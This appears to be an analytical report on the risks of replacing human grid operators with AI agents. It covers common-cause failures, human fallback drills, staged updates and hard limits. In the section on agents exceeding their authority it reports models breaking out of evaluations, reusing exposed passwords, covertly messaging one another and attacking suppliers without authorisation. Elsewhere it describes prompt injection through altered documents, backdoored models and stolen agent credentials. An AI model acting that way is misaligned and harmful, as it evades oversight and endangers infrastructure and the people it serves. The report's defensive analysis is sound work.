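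Staff at the heat plant began restoring its systems at about 7:30 a.m., while the intruder was still in the network, and no customer lost heat or electricity. At first the staff blamed contractors doing maintenance work. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other attacks. An attack that nobody recognises can therefore be recorded as human error, which makes people look less reliable and attacks look rarer than they are.

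In December 2015, intruders took over the remote controls of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and opened breakers at about 30 substations, cutting power to around 225,000 customers. They also damaged the equipment that connected the control rooms to the substations, so operators could not close the breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours.

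Both attacks destroyed remote control. The Polish farms could keep running without it, and the Ukrainian companies had staff who could operate the equipment on site. A company that had replaced those staff with an AI agent, or let their manual skills fade, would have faced a much longer blackout.

### What an AI agent gives an attacker

An AI agent adds shared points of attack. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the Australian science agency CSIRO, gives the example of a grid company whose AI assistant helps staff diagnose faults by consulting manuals, incident reports and suppliers' notices. An attacker alters one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. A tired operator who is short of time accepts it. The attacker has had no direct access to the control room. If the agent acted alone, no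 operator would have a chance to refuse the action.

The altered source might contain false information, such as a wrong limit for a line. It might also contain an instruction to the agent, which security researchers call prompt injection. Language models receive their instructions and the documents they read as the same kind of text, so an agent may follow an instruction hidden in a maintenance report. A human operator would probably question why a report on a transformer contained such an instruction. If ten copies of an agent read the same report, all ten may follow it.

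| Shared point | What an intruder could do with it | Would ordinary tests reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Alter the model so that it misbehaves only when a chosen signal appears | Only if a test happens to include the signal |
| The agent's credentials, which prove its identity to other systems | Send commands to every site in the agent's name | No, because the agent itself hasn't changed |
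| Tools, such as the simulator in which the agent checks its plans | Make an unsafe plan look safe | Only if someone compares the results with another simulator |
| Documents and data the agent reads | Hide an instruction that every copy obeys | Only if the testers plant such instructions themselves |

The credentials may matter most, because even an intruder who knows nothing about AI can use them. An operator's account may work in only one control room, whereas an agent that serves ten rooms may log in to all of them with the same credentials. Giving the agent different credentials for each room takes little effort, but it won't help if all ten sets are stored in the same place.

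The evidence for these routes is uneven. Of the 226 sources Thapa and colleagues reviewed, 157 dealt with the new abilities AI gives attackers and defenders, and only 23 dealt with how failures involving AI spread between systems. The reviewers call the evidence on how failures spread sparse. Their grid example is a scenario, so it helps an assessor find weaknesses but doesn't show how often attackers exploit them.

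### What governments advise

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published joint advice on AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA et al., 2025) says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

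The agencies tell companies to check first whether an established technology, such as automatic reactors for voltage control, would do the job. If a company uses AI, it should limit how much the AI controls without a person's approval, and keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control.

CISA also prefers designs in which data flows out of the control network to the AI, without giving the AI a permanent way in. This suits a forecasting tool, but an agent that operates breakers has to send commands into the network. If the agent runs in its supplier's data centre, the connection it needs is the kind of permanent entry point CISA wants companies to avoid. Running a copy inside each control room would remove that connection, but the copies would still need a source of updates.

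Some of the agencies' advice would help an assessor find points that the sites share. The agencies advise companies to require suppliers to disclose which products contain AI and where the models run, and to make sure they can turn the AI features off. They also advise companies to record the agent's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell its commands from a person's. The advice is not law, and the agencies wrote it before most of the rise in AI's hacking ability during 2026.

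### How AI is changing the cost of an attack

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced AI models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, it contained no deliberate weakness for the models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded.

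The newer model was also much cheaper. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

An attack on a real power company would probably cost more than $168. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit what the public versions of the models will do. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users. However, the models had no internet access, and AISI regards the results as the minimum the models can do.

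Zero Energy also represents a company's office network, with no physical equipment to control. AISI has a separate simulation for industrial systems, called Cooling Tower. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten tries. Leading models still can't do some tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware in which GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top "Elite" category.

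Safeguards on commercial models help only while attackers have to use those models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's restrictions. AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking in 2025, and that the gap later narrowed. It did not predict whether open-weight models would match the best models' most recent jumps in ability.

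Cheaper attacks weaken the protection that separate sites provide. If a skilled team needs three months to break into one site, fifty sites would take it more than 12 years, and most attackers would give up. If an AI could do the work for $168 a site, all fifty would cost $8,400, and copies of the AI could attack them at the same time. A shared account would still be the easier target, but having many sites would no longer be much of a defence in itself. It would matter more whether the sites had different passwords and equipment, so that a method that worked at one would fail at the next.

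So far, AI seems to have made familiar attacks faster and cheaper without introducing new kinds. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Default passwords like those at the Polish farms are therefore becoming more dangerous, though no harder to change. *Cyber chief* (NCSC, 2026) warns that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

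### AI on the defending side

AI also helps defenders. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, as saying that AI allows people to find and fix flaws "faster than ever". Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. AI could also watch for intruders. A person or an AI reading the network records at the smaller Polish heat plant might have noticed the intruder during the week before the attack.

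Infrastructure companies may be slow to benefit. Thapa and colleagues point out that these companies run their equipment continuously and have few opportunities to test changes, so a fix can be available long before it is safe to install. An attacker can also tolerate mistakes that a defender can't. If an attacking agent wrongly concludes that a controller is vulnerable, it wastes a few minutes, but a defending agent that wrongly concludes an intruder has taken over the controller might disconnect it and cause an outage.

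A company can use AI to find flaws and watch for intruders while people still run the control room. The assessor should therefore count these benefits whether the company keeps its human operators or replaces them, and not treat them as an advantage of replacement.

### When the agent exceeds its authority

An agent that exceeds its owner's permission can cause some of the same harm as an intruder. Martin reports that during the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenAI models behind 'unprecedented cybersecurity incident' teamed up to break out* describes OpenAI agents that left each other messages for months without anyone noticing. In simulations by AISI, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often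 than earlier OpenAI models did. These were mostly hacking tests, so they are a weak guide to how often an agent running a grid would behave this way. But such an agent would already have valid credentials and would not need to break in. Its limits should therefore be built into equipment it can't change, as well as included in its instructions.

### Measuring how far an intruder could get

For the imaginary company with ten control rooms, the assessor can begin by listing every account, supplier, tool and network link that reaches more than one room. For each one, the assessor can then assume that an intruder already controls it, and trace which rooms the intruder could reach and which commands would work there. The result might look like this:

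| What the intruder controls | Rooms within reach, people in charge | Rooms within reach, AI agent in charge |
|---|---|---|
| One operator's account | 1 | None, if the company has closed it |
| An equipment supplier's remote access | 6 | 6 |
| The agent's credentials | Does not apply | 10 |
| The agent's update channel | Does not apply | 10 |

In this example, the agent gives an intruder two new ways to reach every room. An intruder could already reach six of the rooms by another route, which the company could close whether or not it installs the agent.

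Network diagrams are not enough for this exercise because they show only the connections engineers intended. In Poland, the settings allowed the important link by mistake. The assessor needs someone to try the connections, including those through other companies' networks.

The company can then hire specialists to attack a copy of the system from each starting point, using the AI tools a real attacker would have. They should record how long each attack took, what it cost, how many rooms it reached and when the staff noticed. CERT Polska recommends including private mobile networks in these tests, and CISA recommends regular test attacks on the AI system itself. Some tests should run while the staff are handling a simulated storm, since a real attacker might wait for a storm.

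The results show how much effort an attacker would need, but not the yearly probability of an attack, which depends on who wants to harm the company and why. The estimate of effort can also go out of date quickly. The median cost of breaking into Zero Energy fell by about 60% from one OpenAI model to the next, so a company that tests its defences only once a year could be relying on an estimate that is several times too high.

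## Testing whether people can take over

If an AI agent fails, or an intruder takes control of it, most companies will plan to have people take over by hand, as crews in Ukraine did in 2015. But after relying on an agent for five years, a company may have nobody on shift who has ever run the system manually, even though its emergency plan calls for it.

### Why automation makes the remaining work harder

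The standard account of this problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which deals mostly with industrial plants. Bainbridge argues that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator to do the rest and monitor the automation. The operator then has to handle rare, difficult cases without the daily practice that used to prepare people for them.

Experienced operators bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while beginners overshoot and correct repeatedly. This skill fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching a screen may control the plant like a beginner. That operator may not be able to tell whether swings in the process come from a fault or from their own clumsy corrections.

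Someone who hasn't been controlling the plant also doesn't know what state it is in. Staff at manually run plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who replaces a failed computer has to start at once, usually because something has gone wrong, and so needs more skill than on a normal day.

Watching the automation is also hard. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and at FirstEnergy in 2003, nobody noticed in time. If a company installs a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than people, then asking people to check those decisions as the computer makes them gives them what Bainbridge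 called "an impossible task".

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It can lead an operator to miss a fault because no alarm went off, or to follow bad advice that other instruments contradict. It is a particular danger when an agent proposes actions and a person approves them. After 500 sound proposals, an operator will expect the next one to be sound, and checking it takes time.

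Checking everything can also make performance worse. Bainbridge describes a study in which operators did worse with a computer aid, because they had to check the computer while still making the decisions themselves.

### How much do people lose?

Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments on this question in a 2014 meta-analysis. They ranked the versions of each system from less to more automated and measured how strongly that ranking correlated with people's performance, on a scale from −1 to 1. More automation went with better performance while the automation worked (0.51), but with worse performance after it failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34).

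The trade-off was sharper, at 0.68 and −0.90, in six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses the action. The second figure comes from only two of them, because the other four didn't measure manual performance after a breakdown. Still, it suggests that people lose most when they stop making the choice themselves.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) supports this. In its experiment, a computer found and identified a target, and either the pilot or the computer decided whether to fire. Pilots who made that decision themselves responded faster on a monitoring task than those working with full automation, and tracked more accurately than those working by hand. A control room could apply this by having the agent offer several plans and letting the operator choose, as GridOptions does.

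Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments like these can predict performance in complex workplaces. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and none had practised with an automation failure beforehand. The results therefore show how people perform when they take over without practice, and a company can improve on that by training its operators.

Evidence from experienced professionals working with AI is more recent, and it conflicts. Some of it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes precancerous growths. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at how well 19 doctors in Poland did without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, the share of unassisted examinations in which they found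 at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Hospitalist quotes the researchers as saying that each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study covered 1,443 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after. It wasn't randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain part of the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), gave several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone.

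A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of five millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
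|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or loss in either group. But the trial can't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with a true fall to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. The AI hadn't improved these doctors' performance, so they may not have come to depend on it.

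Neither study closely resembles a control room run by an agent. The doctors still steered the camera and studied the screen in every examination, so they kept practising most of the job, whereas an operator whose agent does all the switching gets no practice, perhaps for years. The studies make a loss of skill plausible but don't show how large it would be, so a company has to measure it in its own staff.

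### Enough time, enough skill and enough people

The time available for people to take over runs from the agent's failure to the point where harm becomes unavoidable. Suppose a grid can run for 40 minutes after its agent stops. The crew needs two minutes to notice the failure, 20 to understand the state of the grid and five to choose a remedy, and the power station they call on needs ten to respond. That adds up to 37 minutes, which leaves only three to correct any mistake.

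An agent can also use up some of that time before anyone knows there is a problem. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it for as long as possible. For example, an agent might hold the voltage down by connecting one reactor after another, and hand over only when none are left. Requiring it to alert the crew when, say, half the reactors are in use would give them a much better chance of taking over successfully.

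Bainbridge suggested that operators preserve their skill by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or else by practising on a simulator. A simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but people can learn fast, accurate reactions only on a realistic one. Operators also need practice in solving problems they have not met on a simulator. They need more of this training when the agent is more reliable, because they get less practice on the job. A company should include that training in the cost of the agent.

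The number of people needed is easier to calculate. Take a fleet of 1,000 units, such as driverless taxis or unstaffed substations, that each ask for help once in ten hours, for two minutes at a time. The average number of staff busy is:

units × requests per hour × hours per request = 1,000 × 0.1 × 2/60 ≈ 3.3

So the fleet keeps about three people busy, but it needs a few more on duty because requests sometimes bunch together. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, units would wait about two minutes on average with four people on duty, and about seven seconds with six.

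Suppose a regional shock, such as a storm or a power cut, makes every unit need help 30 times as often. Under the formula, the fleet would then need 100 people. If only the usual six were on duty, about nine in ten units would be waiting for help after an hour. Waymo's remote staff had a problem like this in San Francisco in December 2025. Requests may also take longer to handle in an emergency, and at five minutes each the fleet would need 250 people.

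Few companies will keep 100 people on standby for a rare storm, but a company can use the same formula to work out how large a fleet its staff can support. If 20 people can be at their desks within minutes, they can support about 200 units during the storm. To run more than that, the company has to reduce how often units need help or make sure they can wait for it safely.

Control rooms have a similar problem when every copy of an agent fails at once. If each of the imaginary company's ten rooms needs three operators, the company must find 30 people immediately. A relief team of six could run only two of the rooms. Keeping one desk staffed day and night takes about five employees, so covering all 30 desks would take about 150, and the company may have been hoping to save most of their salaries.

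### Tests with pass marks

The company should set its pass marks before the first test, because managers who have already seen a result will be tempted to call it good enough. The marks below are examples. Real ones should come from the human baseline and from how long the grid can safely run without the agent.

| Test | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|
| Unannounced takeover | The crew is in control within 15 minutes, and no line stays over its limit past the last time to decide |
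| Full day of manual operation | No more errors per 1,000 switching steps than before the agent arrived |
| Restoration without the AI or its network | The main hospital has power within two hours and the whole area within eight |
| Takeover of all ten rooms | Every room has a full crew within 30 minutes |

**Unannounced takeovers.** The testers pick a shift at random, including nights and weekends, then either switch the crew to a simulator or take the agent offline while an experienced team stands by. In some drills the agent should stop, and in others it should keep running and give bad instructions, which is harder to notice. The testers record when the crew first suspects a problem, when it takes control and what it does wrong.

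Crews should practice manual operation for full days, because a short drill can't show whether people tire, fall behind or forget routine jobs. They should also work without the agent's displays and alarm filtering, which might disappear in a real failure. The company can keep the agent running in the background, with no power to act, and compare its choices with the crew's.

Manual days carry some risk. If people make twice as many errors as the agent, 12 manual days a year would raise the yearly total by about 3%, a small increase in return for the practice. If managers think a manual day in calm weather is too dangerous, they have no good reason to rely on manual control in a storm.

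In a **timed restoration** test, the crew starts from a simulated blackout with the AI and its network switched off. Losing the network often affects more than the AI, since the staff directory, the switching manual and the telephones may depend on it too. Field crews should travel to real substations and show that they have the keys, the paper diagrams and enough vehicles, even if they don't operate the equipment.

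Ten control rooms could each pass a separate drill using the same six relief operators. Only a drill in all the rooms at once shows whether the company has enough people, and the company should count those who actually turn up.

As with simulator trials, a short run of successes proves little, because a company that passes 20 drills in a row could still fail as many as one in seven real takeovers. The company also needs to repeat the tests, because skills keep fading and experienced operators retire. If it records how long it has been since each person last ran the system by hand, it can check whether scores fall as that gap grows and, if they do, work out how often people need to practise.

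### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. They include safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the supplier must provide such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to:

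- understand its abilities and limits, and detect when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it does
- intervene, or stop it so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state"

The company using the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Article 14 doesn't specify how many people are needed or how quickly they must be able to take over, and it doesn't require them to practise running the service without the AI. Stopping in a safe state is much harder on a power grid than on a railway.

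These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure. Rules for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

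It is also unclear how strictly anyone will test oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to expensive trials of whether the oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a stop button exists, but finding out whether the operator can run the grid after pressing it would take a trial.

The duty will not apply to many systems. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the Commission's draft guidelines, it applies only if the AI directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm and its user is an organisation the government has designated as a critical entity. A system in use before 2 December 2027 is exempt unless its design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore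 install an agent in November 2027 and avoid these rules for years.

The draft examples for power grids are hard to apply. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* classes AI that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability, but not if it detects anomalies for an operator to check, because it then only "enriches" the operator's decisions. An agent that opens breakers to relieve overloads would probably count as a safety component, but none of the examples describes such an agent. An assessor should run the same tests whether or not the law requires them.

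### When people should not count as a fallback

Some failures happen too fast for people to help. Bainbridge argued that a failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process. The voltage rise in Spain in April 2025 was nearly that fast, giving operators 57 seconds. For a failure like this, the assessor should assume that operators can't help and look at what the conventional equipment can do.

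People also shouldn't count as a fallback if all their information comes from the agent or its data feeds. The signallers' check in Wales failed for this reason. Nor should a fallback count if it depends on whatever has just failed. For example, remote operators can't take over if they need the network that went down with the agent.

The assessor should also give no credit to a plan that the company has not tested at full scale, however experienced the staff are. If crews passed 17 of 20 takeover drills, the assessor can give partial credit by using a success rate of about 85%, but only for the kinds of failure in those drills and only for as many rooms as the company can staff at once. In the example above, the relief team of six would cover two rooms, so the assessor should assume that the other eight rooms have no fallback.

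## Limiting how far one failure can spread

A company that can staff only two of its ten control rooms at short notice needs a design in which few failures affect more than two rooms. It can separate the rooms from one another, update them one at a time, use different software in different rooms, restrict what the AI agent may do, and choose what happens when the agent stops. Each measure has drawbacks, and none limits every kind of failure.

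### Groups that cannot affect one another

The company could split its ten rooms into five groups of two, each with its own servers, credentials, data connections and update channel. An intruder who stole one group's credentials would then reach two rooms, and the relief team of six could run both by hand.

The company would have five sets of everything to maintain, and coordination would get worse. Power lines still connect the groups, so two agents that can't see each other's plans may both send power to the same line. The groups can exchange measurements and switching plans in a fixed format. They should not accept commands or free text from each other, because free text could carry a hidden instruction.

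Separation is often less complete than it looks on a diagram. An intruder reached the Polish heat plant through a wind farm whose only connection to the plant was that both used the same mobile network. An assessor can test separation by switching off each thing that one group depends on and seeing whether the other groups keep working.

Separate groups limit the damage from stolen credentials and broken servers. They protect much less against a weakness in the model itself, because if every group runs the same agent, one storm can still cause errors in all ten copies.

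### What staged release would have changed at CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches for intruders on its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that, by Microsoft's estimate, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The software includes AI models, but the update was a file of conventional matching rules.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. The rules could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the program that applied them received only 20. The mismatch was harmless while the rules accepted any value in the 21st place, as they did in all 12 automated test cases and in the first four releases. One of the new rules required a specific value there, so the program tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

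CrowdStrike already released new versions of its software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution applied to rule files, which went to every customer at once to allow a quick response to new attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company relied partly on the success of earlier rule-file releases, none of which had used the 21st place.

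A staged release would have greatly reduced the damage, though it would not have prevented the fault. Computers crashed soon after they received the file, so a short wait after the first stage would have revealed the problem. If that stage had covered 1% of the computers, about 85,000 would have crashed, and at 0.1%, about 8,500. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had already crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of its customers' Windows computers were back online.

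CrowdStrike now releases rule files in stages, waits after each stage, and lets customers decide when to install them. For an AI agent, the equivalent of a rule file might be a new instruction, a changed threshold or an extra document to consult. If a company updates the model one room at a time but changes the instructions everywhere on the same night, a faulty instruction can still affect every room at once.

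Delaying an update is also risky, because a control room without the latest security fix stays vulnerable. An urgent fix can roll out faster, but it should still go to one room first, even if only for an hour.

Updating in stages also works poorly against faults that appear only in rare conditions. Suppose a fault appears in a given room on one day in 1,000. If the company tries the update in one room for 30 days, it has only a 3% chance of seeing the fault before the update goes to the other nine rooms.

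### The backup that stopped 20 seconds later

On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan shut down the system that processes flight plans for British airspace, and then its backup. Both used conventional software. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes how this happened.

The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris and complied with international rules. The software searched for the point where the aircraft would leave British airspace and chose one with the code DVL, for Deauville in France. It then found DVL in the airline's original plan, where the code stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The aircraft therefore seemed to leave British airspace before entering it, and the software disconnected itself to avoid passing what looked like bad data to controllers. The backup took over, received the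 same plan and disconnected too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 or so in busy periods. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and probably cost £75 million to £100 million. It caused no reported safety incidents.

The main system and the backup were in separate rooms, with separate power supplies and data feeds. This protects well against a fire or a broken server, and the designers mainly had hardware failure in mind. But both systems ran the same software on the same type of hardware. The software had processed more than 15 million flight plans without this combination of circumstances arising, so a staged release would almost certainly have missed it.

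The review panel asked why the backup didn't use different software. NATS, the air traffic company, does use different software to back up its most safety-critical systems, such as radar. It said the main obstacle to doing the same for flight plans was the cost of developing a second program, connecting it and proving it safe.

A second program written by another team might have helped in this case. NATS had specified that the software must handle duplicate codes, but the supplier's programmers missed the necessary step. However, Knight and Leveson found that separate teams often make mistakes on the same difficult cases. A backup can also introduce its own faults, as in the 2019 Hong Kong test collision.

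### How nuclear regulators treat shared faults

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has had to decide when a second, different system is worth its cost. A nuclear plant has a protection system that shuts down the reactor when measurements reach dangerous levels. It usually has several identical channels, and if they are digital, one software error can disable them all. These systems are conventional, but their designers face the same problem as a company running ten copies of the same AI agent.

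A 1993 policy required anyone installing a digital protection system to assume that such a shared failure would happen, and to work through every accident in the plant's safety analysis with that failure present. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a "diverse means", either another way to do the same job or a different job that would also keep the plant safe. The control room also needed separate displays and controls so that operators could start critical safety functions by hand.

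In May 2023 the NRC made the policy more flexible. *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023) sets out the new text. An applicant may now show that a shared failure adds little risk, or that measures other than diversity can prevent it or limit its effects. Diversity is still required if the failure matters and the applicant can't show that the other measures are good enough. Separate manual controls are also still required, although an applicant can propose an alternative if the plant's design is as safe.

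The industry had pressed for a change because of the cost of a second system. Writing for the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade body, Campbell (2022) argued in *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations* that the extra equipment, engineering and maintenance discourage plants from replacing obsolete controls with safer digital ones. One utility reported that digital upgrades to its feedwater and turbine controls had cut related emergency shutdowns by 74% to 95%.

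Campbell also argued that diversity does not protect against an important kind of error. Research had found that the leading contributor to events at nuclear plants was mistakes in the requirements, which describe what a system must do. Two systems built to the same mistaken requirement will both do the wrong thing, however different their software is. Campbell preferred to look for these mistakes directly, with methods such as STPA.

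NRC staff agreed that the old policy was too rigid, but for the most important safety systems they would not accept a calculation that good design had made a shared digital failure sufficiently unlikely. Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, wrote that there was too little experience to estimate the likelihood of such a failure with confidence. Staff would instead accept a deliberately pessimistic estimate. For example, an applicant might assume that all the channels fail together once in every 1,000 demands and calculate how much this adds to the risk of damage to the reactor core. If the addition is small even then, the plant may not need a second automatic system.

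The two sides were weighing a known cost against a benefit that nobody could measure. A plant's owner pays for a second system every year, while the accident it guards against will probably never happen there. Campbell's point about delay is serious, because keeping old equipment is also risky. But the fall in emergency shutdowns came from systems that control the plant in normal operation, so it is weak evidence about whether several safety channels could fail together.

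Data on digital failures have been slow to arrive. In June 2026, the NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* still recommended that the agency consider adding these failures to its main system for collecting reliability data. Meanwhile, the NRC is making digital upgrades easier. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) describes a November draft that would remove wording that seemed to bar plants from replacing protection systems without prior NRC approval. The guidance would still address shared software failures.

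For AI agents in control rooms, where there is even less experience, the staff's position is more convincing. An assessor can assume that all ten copies fail at once and ask what would still work. The policy also usefully allows "a different function", so the backup doesn't need to match the agent. A simple automatic scheme that holds the voltage steady for an hour may be enough.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2022), in its letter *SECY-22-0076*, supported the more flexible policy but called for a manual way to shut down the reactor without relying on software. Similarly, grid companies have crews who can operate breakers at the substation.

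### One model or two?

The company could run one supplier's model in five rooms and a second supplier's in the other five. A fault in one model would then leave half the rooms working.

But each model would gain experience half as fast. The company would presumably have chosen the better model for all ten rooms, so the second model is likely to be somewhat worse. Security staff would have two suppliers to watch and two update channels to protect. After an incident, engineers would have to correct one model and then check whether the other had the same weakness, whereas Waymo could correct its whole fleet with one update.

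Suppose a company gives a single model its full attention, and that model has a 2% chance each year of a fault that stops every room using it. If the company divides its attention between two models, the chance rises to 3% for each, with 2% from the model's own faults and 1% from faults that both models share.

| In a given year | One model in ten rooms | Two models in five rooms each |
|---|---|---|
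| All ten rooms fail | 2% | 1% |
| Exactly five rooms fail | never | 3.9% |
| Average number of room failures | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Expected harm, if harm grows with the square of the rooms down | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Using two models instead of one halves the chance of a total failure but makes room failures 50% more common. If harm grows with the square of the number of rooms down, the expected harm is almost the same either way. The result depends heavily on how many faults the models share. If they shared none, the expected harm with two models would fall to about 1.5. If they shared two of the three percentage points, it would rise to 2.5, and the company would have paid more for two models while expecting more harm than with one.

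There is evidence that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which is a strong reason to test a second model on the same emergencies as the first before buying it. Using the second model to check the first has a similar weakness. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* of "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently.

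Backups that work completely differently from the agent are less likely to share its faults. The company could, for instance, keep about 30 human operators to run two of its ten rooms. They would keep their skills, provide a current human baseline and be able to help elsewhere in an emergency. The company would lose a fifth of the savings it hoped for, but it may need many of those people anyway to have a real fallback.

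### Limits the agent cannot change

A separate device between the agent and the breakers can block any command outside fixed limits. These limits might stop the agent from energising a line while a crew is working on it, disconnecting a hospital's last supply, or opening more than three breakers in ten minutes. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) cites international technical guidance that covers this approach, in which safety functions without AI protect equipment that AI controls.

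The device works regardless of why the agent gave a command, so it is equally effective against a software fault, a misleading document and an intruder using the agent's credentials. It can also be simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly. Limiting the number of actions in a given period gives people time to step in, much as a circuit breaker does on a stock exchange.

A limit can also block the right action. Cutting power to customers around Cleveland could have prevented the 2003 blackout, but a device that capped such cuts would have stopped an agent from making them. An operator should therefore be able to briefly lift a limit for one room, using a control that the agent can't reach.

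Engineers can easily set sensible limits for each control room and forget to add them up. If each agent may cut off 50 megawatts of customers without approval, ten agents that misread the same storm can cut off 500 megawatts. A limit for the whole fleet solves this, but all the rooms then depend on the device that enforces it. If that device fails, each room should fall back to a stricter limit of its own.

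The device also needs its own measurements of which lines are in use, separate from the agent's.

### A safe state for each function

An agent that does several jobs needs a safe state for each of them, because stopping may be harmless in one job and dangerous in another.

| Function | If the agent fails | How long this stays safe depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting alarms | Operators see every alarm unsorted | How many alarms the crew can handle |
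| Controlling voltage | Automatic reactors take over | How much capacity the reactors have left |
| Relieving overloads | Switches stay as they are and the crew gets an alert | How soon another line goes over its limit |
| Restoring supply after a blackout | The agent finishes the current step and stops | How long the substation batteries last |

The British flight plan system's safe state worked, and controllers had stored data for the next four hours of flights. But flights change their routes and times, and NATS estimated that after about two hours there would be more changes than staff could enter by hand, so it would have to restrict traffic. A company that counted only the stored data would have expected to have four hours before restricting traffic.

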